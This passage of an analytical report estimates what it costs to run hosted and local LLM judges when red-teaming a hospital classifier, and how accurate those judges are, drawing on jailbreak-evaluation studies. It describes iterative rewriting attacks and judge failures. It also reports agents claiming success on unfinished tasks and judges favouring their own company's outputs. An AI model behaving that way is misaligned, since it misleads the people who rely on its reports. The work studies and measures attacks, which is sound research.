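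The effort setting can affect cost more than the choice between two similarly priced models. When Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it cost 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum, about 36 times as much. A drawing takes far more output than a verdict, so the ratio for a judge will differ. Models also differ in how much they write for the same task. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* reports 110 million output tokens on the firm's main set of benchmarks, compared with a median of 82 million for similar models. Before a full run, the hospital can send a few hundred calls and read the token counts from the provider's responses.

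### Why half-price batches rarely suit a search

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all halve their prices for batches, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Anthropic lets customers combine this discount with caching. A million Opus calls with a cached rubric and no reasoning would then cost $1,300.

An adaptive search can't use most of this discount because each rewording depends on the verdict on the previous one. The hospital could put the current rewording of all 500 messages into one batch, but it would still have to run 2,000 batches one after another. CloudZero, which sells software for monitoring cloud costs, gives 24 hours as the limit for an Anthropic batch. The search would take more than five years if every batch took that long, or 83 days at one hour per batch. An attacker that proposes 50 rewordings at a time would need only 40 batches,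 which would take less than two days at an hour each. But it would get feedback from the judge only 40 times instead of 2,000, which may weaken the attack.

Batches suit final scoring much better, because every rewording left to score is known once the search ends, and the verdicts can arrive in any order. If a lightweight similarity measure guides the search and the judge scores only one final rewording per message, scoring takes 500 calls. These cost $3.20 on Opus at the normal price and $1.60 in a batch. At that volume, the hospital could afford any model in the table.

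OpenAI and Google also sell Flex, a slower online service at half price. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* (2026) describes OpenAI's version as meant for online traffic that can tolerate delay, so a search could use it without waiting for batches. If each of the 2,000 rounds took a minute, the search would finish in about 33 hours. At Flex prices, the run would cost $8,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $80 with GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's price list has no such service for Opus or Haiku.

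### Open-weight models on a provider's machines

Many companies also rent out open-weight models by the token. LMMarketCap, a site that collects prices, lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.14 per million output tokens. It also lists two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 4B at $0.04 for input and $0.08 for output, and Gemma 4 31B at $0.12 and $0.37. At these prices, the million judge calls would cost about $48 with gpt-oss-20b, $62 with Gemma 3 4B and $187 with Gemma 4 31B. The listings are undated, so they are more reliable for the rough size of the bill than for exact prices.

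Haiku and Luna fall within this range, at $160. A small closed model can therefore cost less than a 31-billion-parameter open one, while the cheapest open model costs about a third as much as either. At the bottom of the range, the price differences hardly matter to a hospital, because comparing the offers would take more than $100 of staff time.

For some judgments, chatbot testers can use OpenAI's moderation model, which sorts text into categories of harmful content and which the company's *Pricing* lists as free. The model can't apply the hospital's rubric or decide whether two descriptions of chest pain mean the same thing. *Pricing* also lists gpt-5-nano, an older small model, at $0.05 and $0.40, or $83 for the run.

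### The cost of running the judge locally

With a local model, the hospital pays for processor time instead of tokens:

local cost = calls ÷ (calls per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × price per hour + staff cost

Utilisation is the share of paid time in which the processor does useful work. The number of calls per second depends on the model, the processor and the software, so the hospital should measure it. The rule Ehghaghi and colleagues used for attacks, two operations per parameter for every token, gives a first estimate. By this rule, a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 24 trillion operations for a call of 1,520 tokens (2 × 8 billion × 1,520), and a judge with 30 billion needs about 91 trillion if it uses all its parameters for every token.

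Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre graphics processor, peaks at almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it sustains 400 trillion on this work, it would handle about 16 calls per second with the smaller judge and four with the larger. The assumed rental price is $3 an hour.

| Local judge | Hours for one million calls at full use | Rent at full use | Rent at half use |
|---|---|---|---|
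| 8 billion parameters | 17 | $51 | $101 |
| 30 billion parameters | 63 | $190 | $380 |

The speed and the rent are both assumptions, but the resulting costs are close to what hosts charge for similar models, such as the $187 for Gemma 4 31B. That price has to cover the host's processors, staff and profit, so a hospital is unlikely to do the same work for much less. It would need cheaper hardware or busier processors than the host has, and a single hospital's test is unlikely to generate as steady a load as thousands of customers.

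Adaptive search makes it harder to keep a dedicated judge busy, because the judge sits idle while the attacker writes a new rewording and the target classifies it. If the hospital attacked one message at a time and each attempt took one second, the million attempts would take 278 hours and cost $833 in rent, more than five times the Haiku bill. Attacking many messages in parallel keeps the processor busier, since the judge can assess one message while the attacker rewords another. Providers of hosted judges bill only for tokens, so a slow search costs no more than a fast one.

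Ehghaghi and colleagues published timings that can be used to check the estimates. At the pace of their template and rewriting attacks, a million attempts would take at least 250 to 500 hours on one processor, or $750 to $1,500 at $3 an hour. Their timings also include generating the target's written answers, which the hospital's classifier doesn't produce, so the judge alone would be faster. But a research team that writes its own test code probably won't match the speeds in the table on the first try.

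Moving the million calls from Opus to Haiku saves $6,240. Moving them from Haiku to an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented processor at 50% utilization saves another $59, excluding setup labor. About 99% of the total saving therefore comes from choosing a small model. With a 30-billion-parameter judge at the same utilization, moving from Haiku to the local model would cost an extra $220.

### How many calls it takes to break even

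Setting up a local judge has a fixed cost. Someone has to install the model, make the software run many calls at once, check that the answers come back in the right form and repair whatever breaks. If *S* is this cost, *h* the hosted price per call and *l* the local price per call, the local model becomes cheaper after

*N* = *S* ÷ (*h* − *l*)

calls. If *l* is larger than *h*, it never does.

Suppose setup takes two working days at $75 an hour, or $1,200, and the local judge has 8 billion parameters and runs at half utilization. Local software can reuse the processed rubric too, which cuts the input the judge has to process to about a third and its rental cost to about $35 per million calls.

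| Hosted model replaced | Break-even without a cached rubric | Break-even with the rubric cached on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94,000 calls | 240,000 calls |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 190,000 calls | 470,000 calls |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20 million calls | 34 million calls |

Compared with Opus without caching, the local judge breaks even after 95 messages at 2,000 attempts each, less than a fifth of the planned test. Compared with Haiku, it would break even only if the hospital ran the entire test 20 times. A 30-billion-parameter local judge would break even with Opus at about 200,000 calls, but never with Haiku at these rates, because each of its calls costs more than twice as much as a Haiku call.

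If Haiku uses 300 reasoning tokens per call and the local judge uses none, the hosted bill rises to $310 per million calls and the break-even point falls to 5.7 million calls. That comparison is fair only if the local judge is as accurate without reasoning as Haiku is with it. But if setup and repairs took two weeks of staff time instead of two days, the break-even point against Haiku without reasoning would rise to 100 million calls.

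Buying hardware instead of renting it raises the fixed cost and lowers the cost per call. A $10,000 workstation that sustained 100 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the speed assumed for the H100, would finish the million calls in 68 hours and use about $10 of electricity. Compared with Opus, the savings would cover the workstation and setup after 1.75 million calls, or less than two runs of the test. Compared with Haiku, that would take 75 million calls, or seven months of continuous use. If the hospital already owns such a machine and it stands idle at night, only the setup and electricity count, and break-even against Haiku drops to 8 million calls.

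If a privacy rule stops a hospital from sending its messages to a provider, the hospital has to run its models locally. For a small judge, this takes an estimated few hundred dollars of computing and some days of staff time, which most organisations that run adversarial tests could probably afford.

### What the largest open-weight models need

The cost of judging locally changes if small models turn out not to be accurate enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes after compression, so it needs at least 18 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to load, and more to hold the text it is processing. A realistic minimum would be three servers with eight H100s each, which would rent for $72 an hour at $3 per H100.

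With about 104 billion parameters active at a time, the model needs about 316 trillion operations per judge call, roughly 3.5 times as many as a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters. If all 24 processors ran at the speed assumed above, they would finish the million calls in about nine hours for $660. In practice they would be slower, because a model spread over three servers loses time moving data between them. At a quarter of the speed, the run would take 37 hours and cost about $2,600, still well below the $6,400 for Opus without caching.

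A large local judge can therefore be cheaper than a large hosted one, but only if the hospital rents the servers for short periods and keeps them busy. A week's rent is about $12,100, however many calls the judge handles. Buying 24 processors at $30,000 each would cost $720,000, enough to pay for more than 112 runs of the test on Opus.

General benchmarks mostly measure difficult work such as programming and scientific reasoning, where the strongest closed models have the clearest advantage. That advantage may not carry over to a judge's task of comparing two short messages, so these benchmarks aren't enough to decide whether the hospital needs such a model.

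### Are open models still the cheaper choice?

Ordinary evaluations run each question once. In May 2026, one such run of an oncology benchmark cost $2.07 on GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $20.68 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced hosted model from Anthropic. For a single run, the $18.61 difference is too small to affect the choice of model. With 2,000 attempts on every question and the same token use per attempt, the benchmark would cost $4,140 on GLM-5 and $41,360 on Sonnet.

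Low-priced closed models have since become much cheaper. Willison notes that Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times as much as its successor, Haiku 5.5. The hospital's million judge calls would have cost $1,600 on Haiku 4.5, about 33 times as much as on gpt-oss-20b and about nine times as much as on Gemma 4 31B at the prices LMMarketCap lists. On Haiku 5.5 they cost $160, about three times as much as on gpt-oss-20b and slightly less than on Gemma 4 31B.

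The new prices also change the oncology comparison. Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 30 times as much as Haiku 5.5. Assuming the same amount of text, and 30% more tokens because Haiku's tokenizer divides it differently, the benchmark would cost about 90 cents on Haiku, less than half of what it cost on GLM-5. It would still cost about $18 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the current mid-priced model. Much of the disagreement over the cost of open models comes from comparing them with different closed models. Open models remain much cheaper than mid-priced and large closed models, but they are not always cheaper than small ones.

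Supporters of open models also argue that a provider can raise its prices at any time. Google doubled the prices of its two most capable Gemini 4 models on December 1, 2026, when an introductory offer ended (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). A run that cost $3,200 on Gemini 4 Carbon on November 30 cost $6,400 the next day. Several of Google's cheaper Flash models will double in price on January 1, 2027, according to Google Cloud. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer can switch hosts if one raises its price, or run the model locally if they all do.

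But prices have also fallen. Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI cut Luna's from $0.20 and $1.20 to $0.10 and $0.50 between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. A hospital that bought a $10,000 workstation to avoid paying for Haiku 4.5 would have expected to recover the cost of the workstation and setup after about 7 million judge calls. At Haiku 5.5 prices, it would need 75 million.

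Lower prices usually come with new models, and changing judges can make old and new attack success rates hard to compare. Anthropic promises to keep Haiku 5.5 available only until October 7, 2027. A hospital that repeats its test every year may then have to switch to another judge and check it against human verdicts again. If two people each re-judged 150 rewordings at two minutes apiece, the work would take ten hours. At $75 an hour, that is $750, more than the cost of four complete runs of the test on Haiku. For tests repeated over several years, avoiding the cost of replacing a hosted judge may therefore be a better reason to keep an open-weight one than the price per token.

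## How accurate large and small judges are on a single response

The third premise in the case for local models is that a small judge's verdicts are good enough, since otherwise it saves no money. The evidence mostly supports this premise for small models trained to judge and mostly contradicts it for those that are only prompted. Trained judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters have come within a few points of the best hosted ones, while in one test an untrained model of about that size missed more than 80% of the harmful answers. Large hosted models usually beat untrained small ones, but the largest or newest model is not always the most accurate.

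### From GPT-4 to an open judge

Most of the evidence comes from attacks on chatbots. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an iterative rewriting attack called PAIR and compared judges for it. Three experts labelled 100 answers, about half of them successful attacks, and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. In the paper's July 2024 revision, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority on 88% of the answers. Among the open alternatives, a 13-billion-parameter classifier from a competition matched it on 81%, a list of refusal phrases on 80%, Meta's guard model Llama Guard on 76%, and a small BERT classifier on 66%.

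The researchers still chose Llama Guard because anyone could rerun it and its false positive rate was 7%, compared with 16% for GPT-4. They thought it more important to avoid counting harmless answers as successes than to catch every success. However, Llama Guard missed 47% of the successful attacks, while GPT-4 missed only 7%.

A year later, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on 300 answers. 100 of these came from harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, included to catch judges that react to alarming words.

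| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (open, prompted) | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 (hosted, prompted) | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 (open, trained, 8 billion parameters) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench classifier (open, trained, 13 billion) | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard (open, trained, 7 billion) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
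| List of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

The gap between Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 is one answer out of 300. Chao and colleagues chose the open model because GPT-4 was expensive to query and could change. Their result shows that an open judge could match a leading hosted one in 2024. It is weaker evidence about small judges, because the model's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for one H100. The best small judge in the table, Llama Guard 2, was three points behind, which is about the margin of error for 300 answers.

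### When a judge changes or refuses

The PAIR comparison also shows that accuracy can differ between versions of the same judge. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 88%, but a version from January 2024 scored 74% on the same 100 answers, and the share of successful attacks it missed was 51%, up from 7%. If a tester made 100 attempts and half truly succeeded, the older version would report about 55 successes (93% of the real ones and 16% of the failures), and the newer one about 28. If the provider switched to the newer version between two tests without changing the model's name, the reported success rate would fall by about half even if the target had not changed.

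A stricter reading of the same instructions can have an even larger effect. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the scoring rubric of StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark, on several OpenAI models. Using the rubric, GPT-4o-mini identified about a quarter of the successful attacks, while GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, identified none. The researchers attribute this to the rubric's demand for specific and convincing answers, which they say a more capable model applies more harshly.

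Rate limits can also force a change of model. Keeman and Keeman planned to use a preview version of a Google model for *aipsy-judge*, but Google allowed only about 8.5 requests a minute, so they changed to an older model before collecting any data. At 8.5 requests a minute, the hospital's million judge calls would take about 82 days.

To keep results comparable when the judge changes, a tester can store every response along with a set of human-labelled examples. The new judge then scores the old responses as well as the new ones, and the labelled examples show whether it is stricter than the old judge. This takes extra calls, but it works even after the provider has retired the old judge.

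Judges can also refuse to grade, because developers train chat models to avoid harmful content and a judge has to read a great deal of it. Chao and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B often refused when given the prompt that worked for GPT-4, so they had to write a new one. The 8-billion-parameter version often refused even with the new prompt, so they tested only the larger model. Both are open-weight models, so running a judge locally doesn't prevent refusals.

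The testing code has to treat a judge's refusal to grade an answer as a missing verdict. If the code counts anything other than "yes" as "no", it will record the refusal as a failed attack, and this may happen most often on the most harmful answers. The hospital could run into the same problem with messages about overdoses or self-harm.

### A trained classifier and three prompted models

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four small judges on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. One was the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to recognise successful attacks. The other three were general chat models, given a short rubric and told to answer only "yes" or "no". All four ran on a single modest graphics processor, with their parameters compressed to 4 bits.

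The last column below follows from Gao's figures. It shows the attack success rate that each judge would have reported for the same answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 62.1% | 8% |
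| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 57.1% | 3% |

The classifier missed few harmful answers but wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. The prompted models were usually right when they flagged an answer, but two of them rarely flagged any. Since 55% of the answers were harmless, a judge that flagged nothing would have been 55% accurate, and Qwen2.5-3B barely improved on that. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision of the four judges but was not the best overall.

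Gao recommends trained classifiers over prompted models and found that harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer can flip a judge's verdict, especially a prompted judge's. The size of the classifier's lead is uncertain. The 596 answers come from a set that the classifier's developers built to validate it, which may have favored it. Gao also did not tune the prompts, and the chat models had to answer in one word, with no room to reason.

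Recall can depend heavily on the prompt. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several published judging prompts on the same set of answers, and its recall ranged from 0% to 99%. Gao's low recall figures come from three models given one prompt, so better wording might raise them considerably.

Gao also did not test a large hosted judge. The experiment shows that a trained small judge can beat untrained small ones, but it does not show how either compares with the large models a hospital would rent.

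### Hosted models and guard models on the same labels

A few 2026 studies tested hosted judges and guard models on the same human-labelled data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers as safe or unsafe without seeing any automated verdicts, then gave four judges the same rubric.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
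|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (small, hosted) | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small, hosted) | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 (small, open, trained) | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (mid-priced, hosted) | 82.0% |

The most expensive of the three hosted models came last, below an 8-billion-parameter guard model from 2024. The two-point gap at the top means little with 200 answers, but the eleven-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet 5 amounts to 22 answers. GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage because the researchers used it as their judge throughout and built their dataset with it. In 13 of its 14 errors, it rated an answer safe that people had labelled unsafe.

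Larger hosted models can also agree well with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.86 with one human annotator on whether each of 185 answers gave usable harmful content. The answers were in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two.

Guard models vary widely in accuracy, and size explains little of the variation. *RealGuard* (2026) compares them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on five sets of labelled answers. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, scored 81.1, while Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, scored 65.1. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, scored 64.4 because it missed nearly half of the harmful answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a similar pattern on six English benchmarks, where the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard averaged 81.4 and Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma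 averaged 65.6.

WildGuard is one of the better guard models, but an audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that it labelled many refusals as compliance and few compliant answers as refusals. With WildGuard as the judge, a test that counts any compliance as a success would therefore give too high a success rate.

Differences in accuracy between judges are harder to predict when requests are disguised. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated judges on four large models' answers to Chinese requests, most of which had been altered by one of 21 methods. No judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate on the altered requests, and two of the methods lowered recall for all seven. The reference labels were based on agreement among several models, and experts checked only samples,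 so they are weaker evidence than labels made entirely by people. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human-verified labels and found that judges became much less accurate when several conditions changed at once.

### Three hosted judges and a local one on mental-health conversations

Harmful requests are a fairly narrow test of judgment. Keeman and Keeman studied whether chatbots respond safely to a distressed person, which is closer to the hospital's work. They had chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce 3,000 messages in scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. One hosted model from each company scored every message from 0 to 5 on six qualities and noted whether the user was in crisis. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two models from their makers' cheaper ranges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini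 2.5 Flash.

The judges agreed well on whether there was a crisis, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on the overall score (0.40) and on empathy (0.24). Gemini judged that the reply mishandled the crisis in 9.7% of crisis messages, compared with 26.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and 30.8% for Claude. Gemini gave full marks to one reply that was warm but didn't tell a user in immediate danger how to get help.

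Keeman and Keeman also report self-preference. Gemini scored messages from Google's chatbot 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, while GPT-5.4-mini and Claude each scored their own company's messages about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. These figures mix favouritism with general leniency. The published averages imply that Gemini also scored the other companies' messages about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, so roughly 0.4 of the 0.99 points are specific to Google's messages.

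The same subtraction gives Claude a gap of about 0.8 points in favour of its own company's messages. It scored other companies' messages about 0.9 points lower than the other judges did, but Anthropic's only 0.12 lower. Either gap could reflect real differences between the chatbots. Still, a judge from one of the companies being compared is a risky choice.

Untrained open models did worse. Keeman and Keeman tried seven, and six failed. Three could not reliably produce scores in the required format, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, gave usable output for only 22% of messages. The other three followed the format but gave almost everything a 4 or 5. Qwen3-14B found 2% of the failures and Qwen3-8B found none, so nearly doubling the size made almost no difference.

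The exception was Google's Gemma 4 26B, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. The researchers trained it further on a corrected set of scores, which took under five hours on one processor. The trained model, aipsy-judge-1.0, runs on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory, so the transcripts stay in-house. The figures below, except in the last row, measure agreement with the corrected scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

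| Quality judged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Whether there is a crisis | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Crisis handling | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Respect for boundaries | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Safety of advice | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Share of failures found | 22% | 49% |

The trained judge found 92% of the crises, but it still missed half of the failures and got slightly worse on advice and boundaries. The first trained version had stopped reporting the crisis flag on nearly every message. When the researchers compressed the finished model to 4 bits per parameter, about 16% of its outputs broke off early, so they had to use 8 bits instead.

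The corrected scores are a weak standard of truth. Keeman and Keeman built them by blending the three hosted judges' scores, with weights that depended on how each judge compared with a single psychologist, who had also helped design the rubric, on 173 messages. They acknowledge that the claim that the local judge grades more faithfully than any single hosted one is true by construction. The table covers all 3,000 messages, and the roughly 2,767 training examples seem to come from the same pool, so much of the gain may be on messages the model had already seen. A validation study with several raters is still under way.

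Better data can improve this method only so far, because all three hosted judges scored flattery as empathy, and a model trained on a blend of their scores will mostly learn the same mistake.

### Splitting one verdict into several calls

A tester can also try to make a small model more accurate without training it, by splitting the judgment into easier steps. In *JailMeter*, one call cuts the target's answer into pieces and another selects the pieces relevant to the original request. Two more calls rate whether the selection is relevant and free of padding, and the selection step repeats using their comments. When the ratings stop improving, a final call judges only the selected text. On a sample of 50 answers, the process averaged 10.1 calls and 54 seconds per verdict.

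Huang and colleagues tested the method on 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini, leaving out obvious refusals. People had labelled 73 of them as successful attacks, so a judge that labelled every answer a failed attack would reach 78% accuracy.

| Judge | Calls per verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one detailed prompt | 1 | 87.9% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, in steps | about 10 | 97.3% | 93% | 95% |
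| GPT-4o, in steps | at least 5 | 91.2% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one detailed prompt | 1 | 81.7% | 70% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, in steps | at least 5 | 79.4% | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the steps | 1 | 95.2% | 88% | 90% |

Splitting the task into steps helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal but made the untrained Qwen model worse. Qwen's recall fell from 32% to 7%, perhaps because it picked out the wrong evidence and left nothing for the final step to find. Splitting the task therefore suits a model that can already do each part. GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but was less accurate, because it wrongly judged 19 failed attacks successful, compared with 5 for GPT-4o-mini.

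The last row has the most useful result for a local judge. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini work through thousands of other answers in steps, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,477 of the resulting records. The trained model gives its verdict in one call and scored within about two points of the full step-by-step procedure. It used about a twelfth of the tokens but still took 19 seconds per verdict because it writes out its reasoning.

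These scores depend on how Huang and colleagues define success. They count an attack as successful only if the answer is complete and on topic, and their prompts and training data follow that rule. The rival judges in their comparison look for harmful or policy-breaking content, so they were scored against a standard they were not designed for. Llama Guard, for example, found none of the 73 successes.

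Debate is another way to use extra calls. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a critic model argues that an answer is unsafe, a defender model argues that it is safe, and a third model reads the exchange and decides. (This defender does not protect the target.) Before the debate, separate calls screen for refusals, choose five aspects of safety to discuss and strip out irrelevant text.

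They tested this on 11,100 human-labelled answers, far more than any of the other chatbot studies labelled by hand. The call counts below assume one call per stage and two per round, and are upper limits because the debate stops early if the two sides agree or repeat themselves.

| Judge | Calls per verdict, at most | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 4 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-14B, 1 round | 6 | 0.696 |
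| Qwen3-14B, 2 rounds | 8 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-14B, 3 rounds | 10 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-14B, 5 rounds | 14 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 1 | 0.759 |

One round gave most of the benefit, and rounds after the third made the verdicts slightly worse. With three rounds, a 14-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4o at 46% of the cost in mid-2025 prices. GPT-4o may have had a small advantage because its scores helped decide which human labels got a second review, although the reviewers did not see those scores. Trained guard models did badly here, with a kappa of about zero for Llama Guard 3, which is no better than chance, and 0.35 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma.

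A survey, *SoK* (2026), also found that judges made up of several models came closest to human labels. The attack success rate they measured differed from the rate based on human labels by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for Llama Guard and 11.7 for a single yes-or-no prompt.

At ten calls per verdict, the hospital's million verdicts would require ten million calls. If its attack waited for a 54-second verdict after each of 2,000 attempts, a single message would take 30 hours. Stepwise judging and debate are therefore easier to justify for final scoring than during the search.

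### Training a small judge on many verdicts

Training happens before the judge is used, so it adds no calls when the judge runs. The largest test of this approach examined whether agents completed their tasks, not whether their answers were harmful. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 records of AI agents operating computers and phones. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers then tested 27 judges, giving each the agent's written steps and last five screenshots.

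They also trained two open judges, called OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 verdicts from several strong models, keeping a run only if almost all the models agreed. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a judge labels correctly and the share of failures it labels correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The hard set has 284 runs, and the human annotators had disagreed on most of them.

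| Judge | All runs | Hard runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (large, hosted) | 90.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 87.1% | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (large, open) | 87.3% | 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small, hosted) | 84.0% | 56.2% |
| OS-Shepherd, 35 billion parameters (open, trained) | 85.6% | 64.3% |
| OS-Shepherd, 9 billion (open, trained) | 86.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion (open, untrained) | 77.0% | 50.1% |
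| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion (open, untrained) | 73.0% | 50.2% |

The trained judge with 9 billion parameters beat an untrained one with 235 billion by nine points overall and twelve on the hard runs. It also beat Haiku 4.5, but Opus 4.8 beat it by almost four points overall and eight on the hard runs. Opus cost about $100 for the full set, or ten cents per verdict. The trained judges cost 30 to 60 times less than the leading hosted ones.

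Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as finished. The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account of its work, and a failed run often ended with a claim of success. Rerunning the same judge would not fix this. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on the same input with some randomness in the output, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. A majority vote of the top three judges scored only about one point higher than the best judge alone.

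### Which judges to expect good verdicts from

Training for the task is the best predictor of a small judge's accuracy. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's recall from 32% to 90% when the model answered in a single call. But a trained judge can be less accurate on other data. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on the answers in Gao's test, which came from the classifier's own validation set, but 78% accurate in *JailbreakBench* and 80% in *JailMeter*, where always answering "no" scores almost as well. A guard model's published score may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another organisation's data.

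Size matters most when training and procedure are the same. In the debate experiments, kappa rose from 0.64 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.65 with 8 billion and 0.73 with 14 billion. Across different model families, or guard models with different training data, size is a much weaker predictor of accuracy. Very large models have the clearest advantage on hard cases, such as the agent runs on which annotators disagreed, but even there the best judge was wrong about 30% of the time.

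Where a model runs does not in itself affect its accuracy. Hosted judges did well in these tests because providers sell capable models, and Llama-3-70B, a capable open model, matched GPT-4. Hosted models also helped to train the best small judges. All three trained local judges from 2026, in *JailMeter*, *OSReward* and *aipsy-judge*, learned from verdicts that came wholly or partly from hosted models. An organisation with private data could train a judge the same way on public or invented examples, then run it on its own machines.

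The direction of the errors is also fairly predictable. Untrained judges tend to accept bad responses, as did the small models in Gao's test, the open models judging mental-health conversations, and most judges of computer-using agents. In a test for harmful answers, this makes the target look safer than it is. Trained classifiers can make the opposite error, as the HarmBench classifier did.

These studies are indirect evidence for the hospital because none of them tested its judge's task, which is deciding whether two patient messages mean the same thing. Their hosted judges are also older than Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest hosted options in the price comparison. The hospital would have to label some of its own rewordings and try several judges on them. If nurses labelled 200 pairs and a judge agreed with them on 90%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either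 way. If only 60 of those pairs kept their meaning, a recall of 90% would have a margin of about eight points, so the sample should include plenty of pairs that keep their meaning.

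## How judge errors add up over thousands of attempts

A judge can be right about 99.9% of failed attempts and still badly distort the result of a long search. An attack needs only one positive verdict per message, so false successes accumulate by the same formula as real ones. If every attempt truly fails, the judge's false positive rate is *f* and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *n* attempts is

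1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| False positive rate | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 2,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 18% | 63% |

Suppose the hospital allows 2,000 attempts per message, and 20% of its messages have a rewording that misleads the classifier. If the judge's false positive rate is 0.1%, the reported attack success rate would be about 89%. At 0.01%, it would be about 35%. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% per message, the judge could make no more than one false positive in about 39,000 failed attempts.

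The judges compared earlier had false positive rates of 7% or more on single chatbot answers, but those test sets contained many borderline answers. Most failed attempts in a search are easier to dismiss. In the hospital's test, a line of code rejects every rewording that leaves the label unchanged. A false success then happens only when a rewording flips the label by changing the meaning and the judge wrongly accepts it as equivalent. If 2% of failed attempts flip the label and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of those, *f* is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. A judge that correctly rejects 95% of these label-flipping rewordings is therefore enough to produce the 86% in the table.

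Missed successes matter less in a long search, as long as the misses are independent. Qwen2.5-7B found only 17% of the harmful answers in Gao's test. If an attack drew 20 harmful answers to the same request, a judge with that recall would catch at least one of them 98% of the time.

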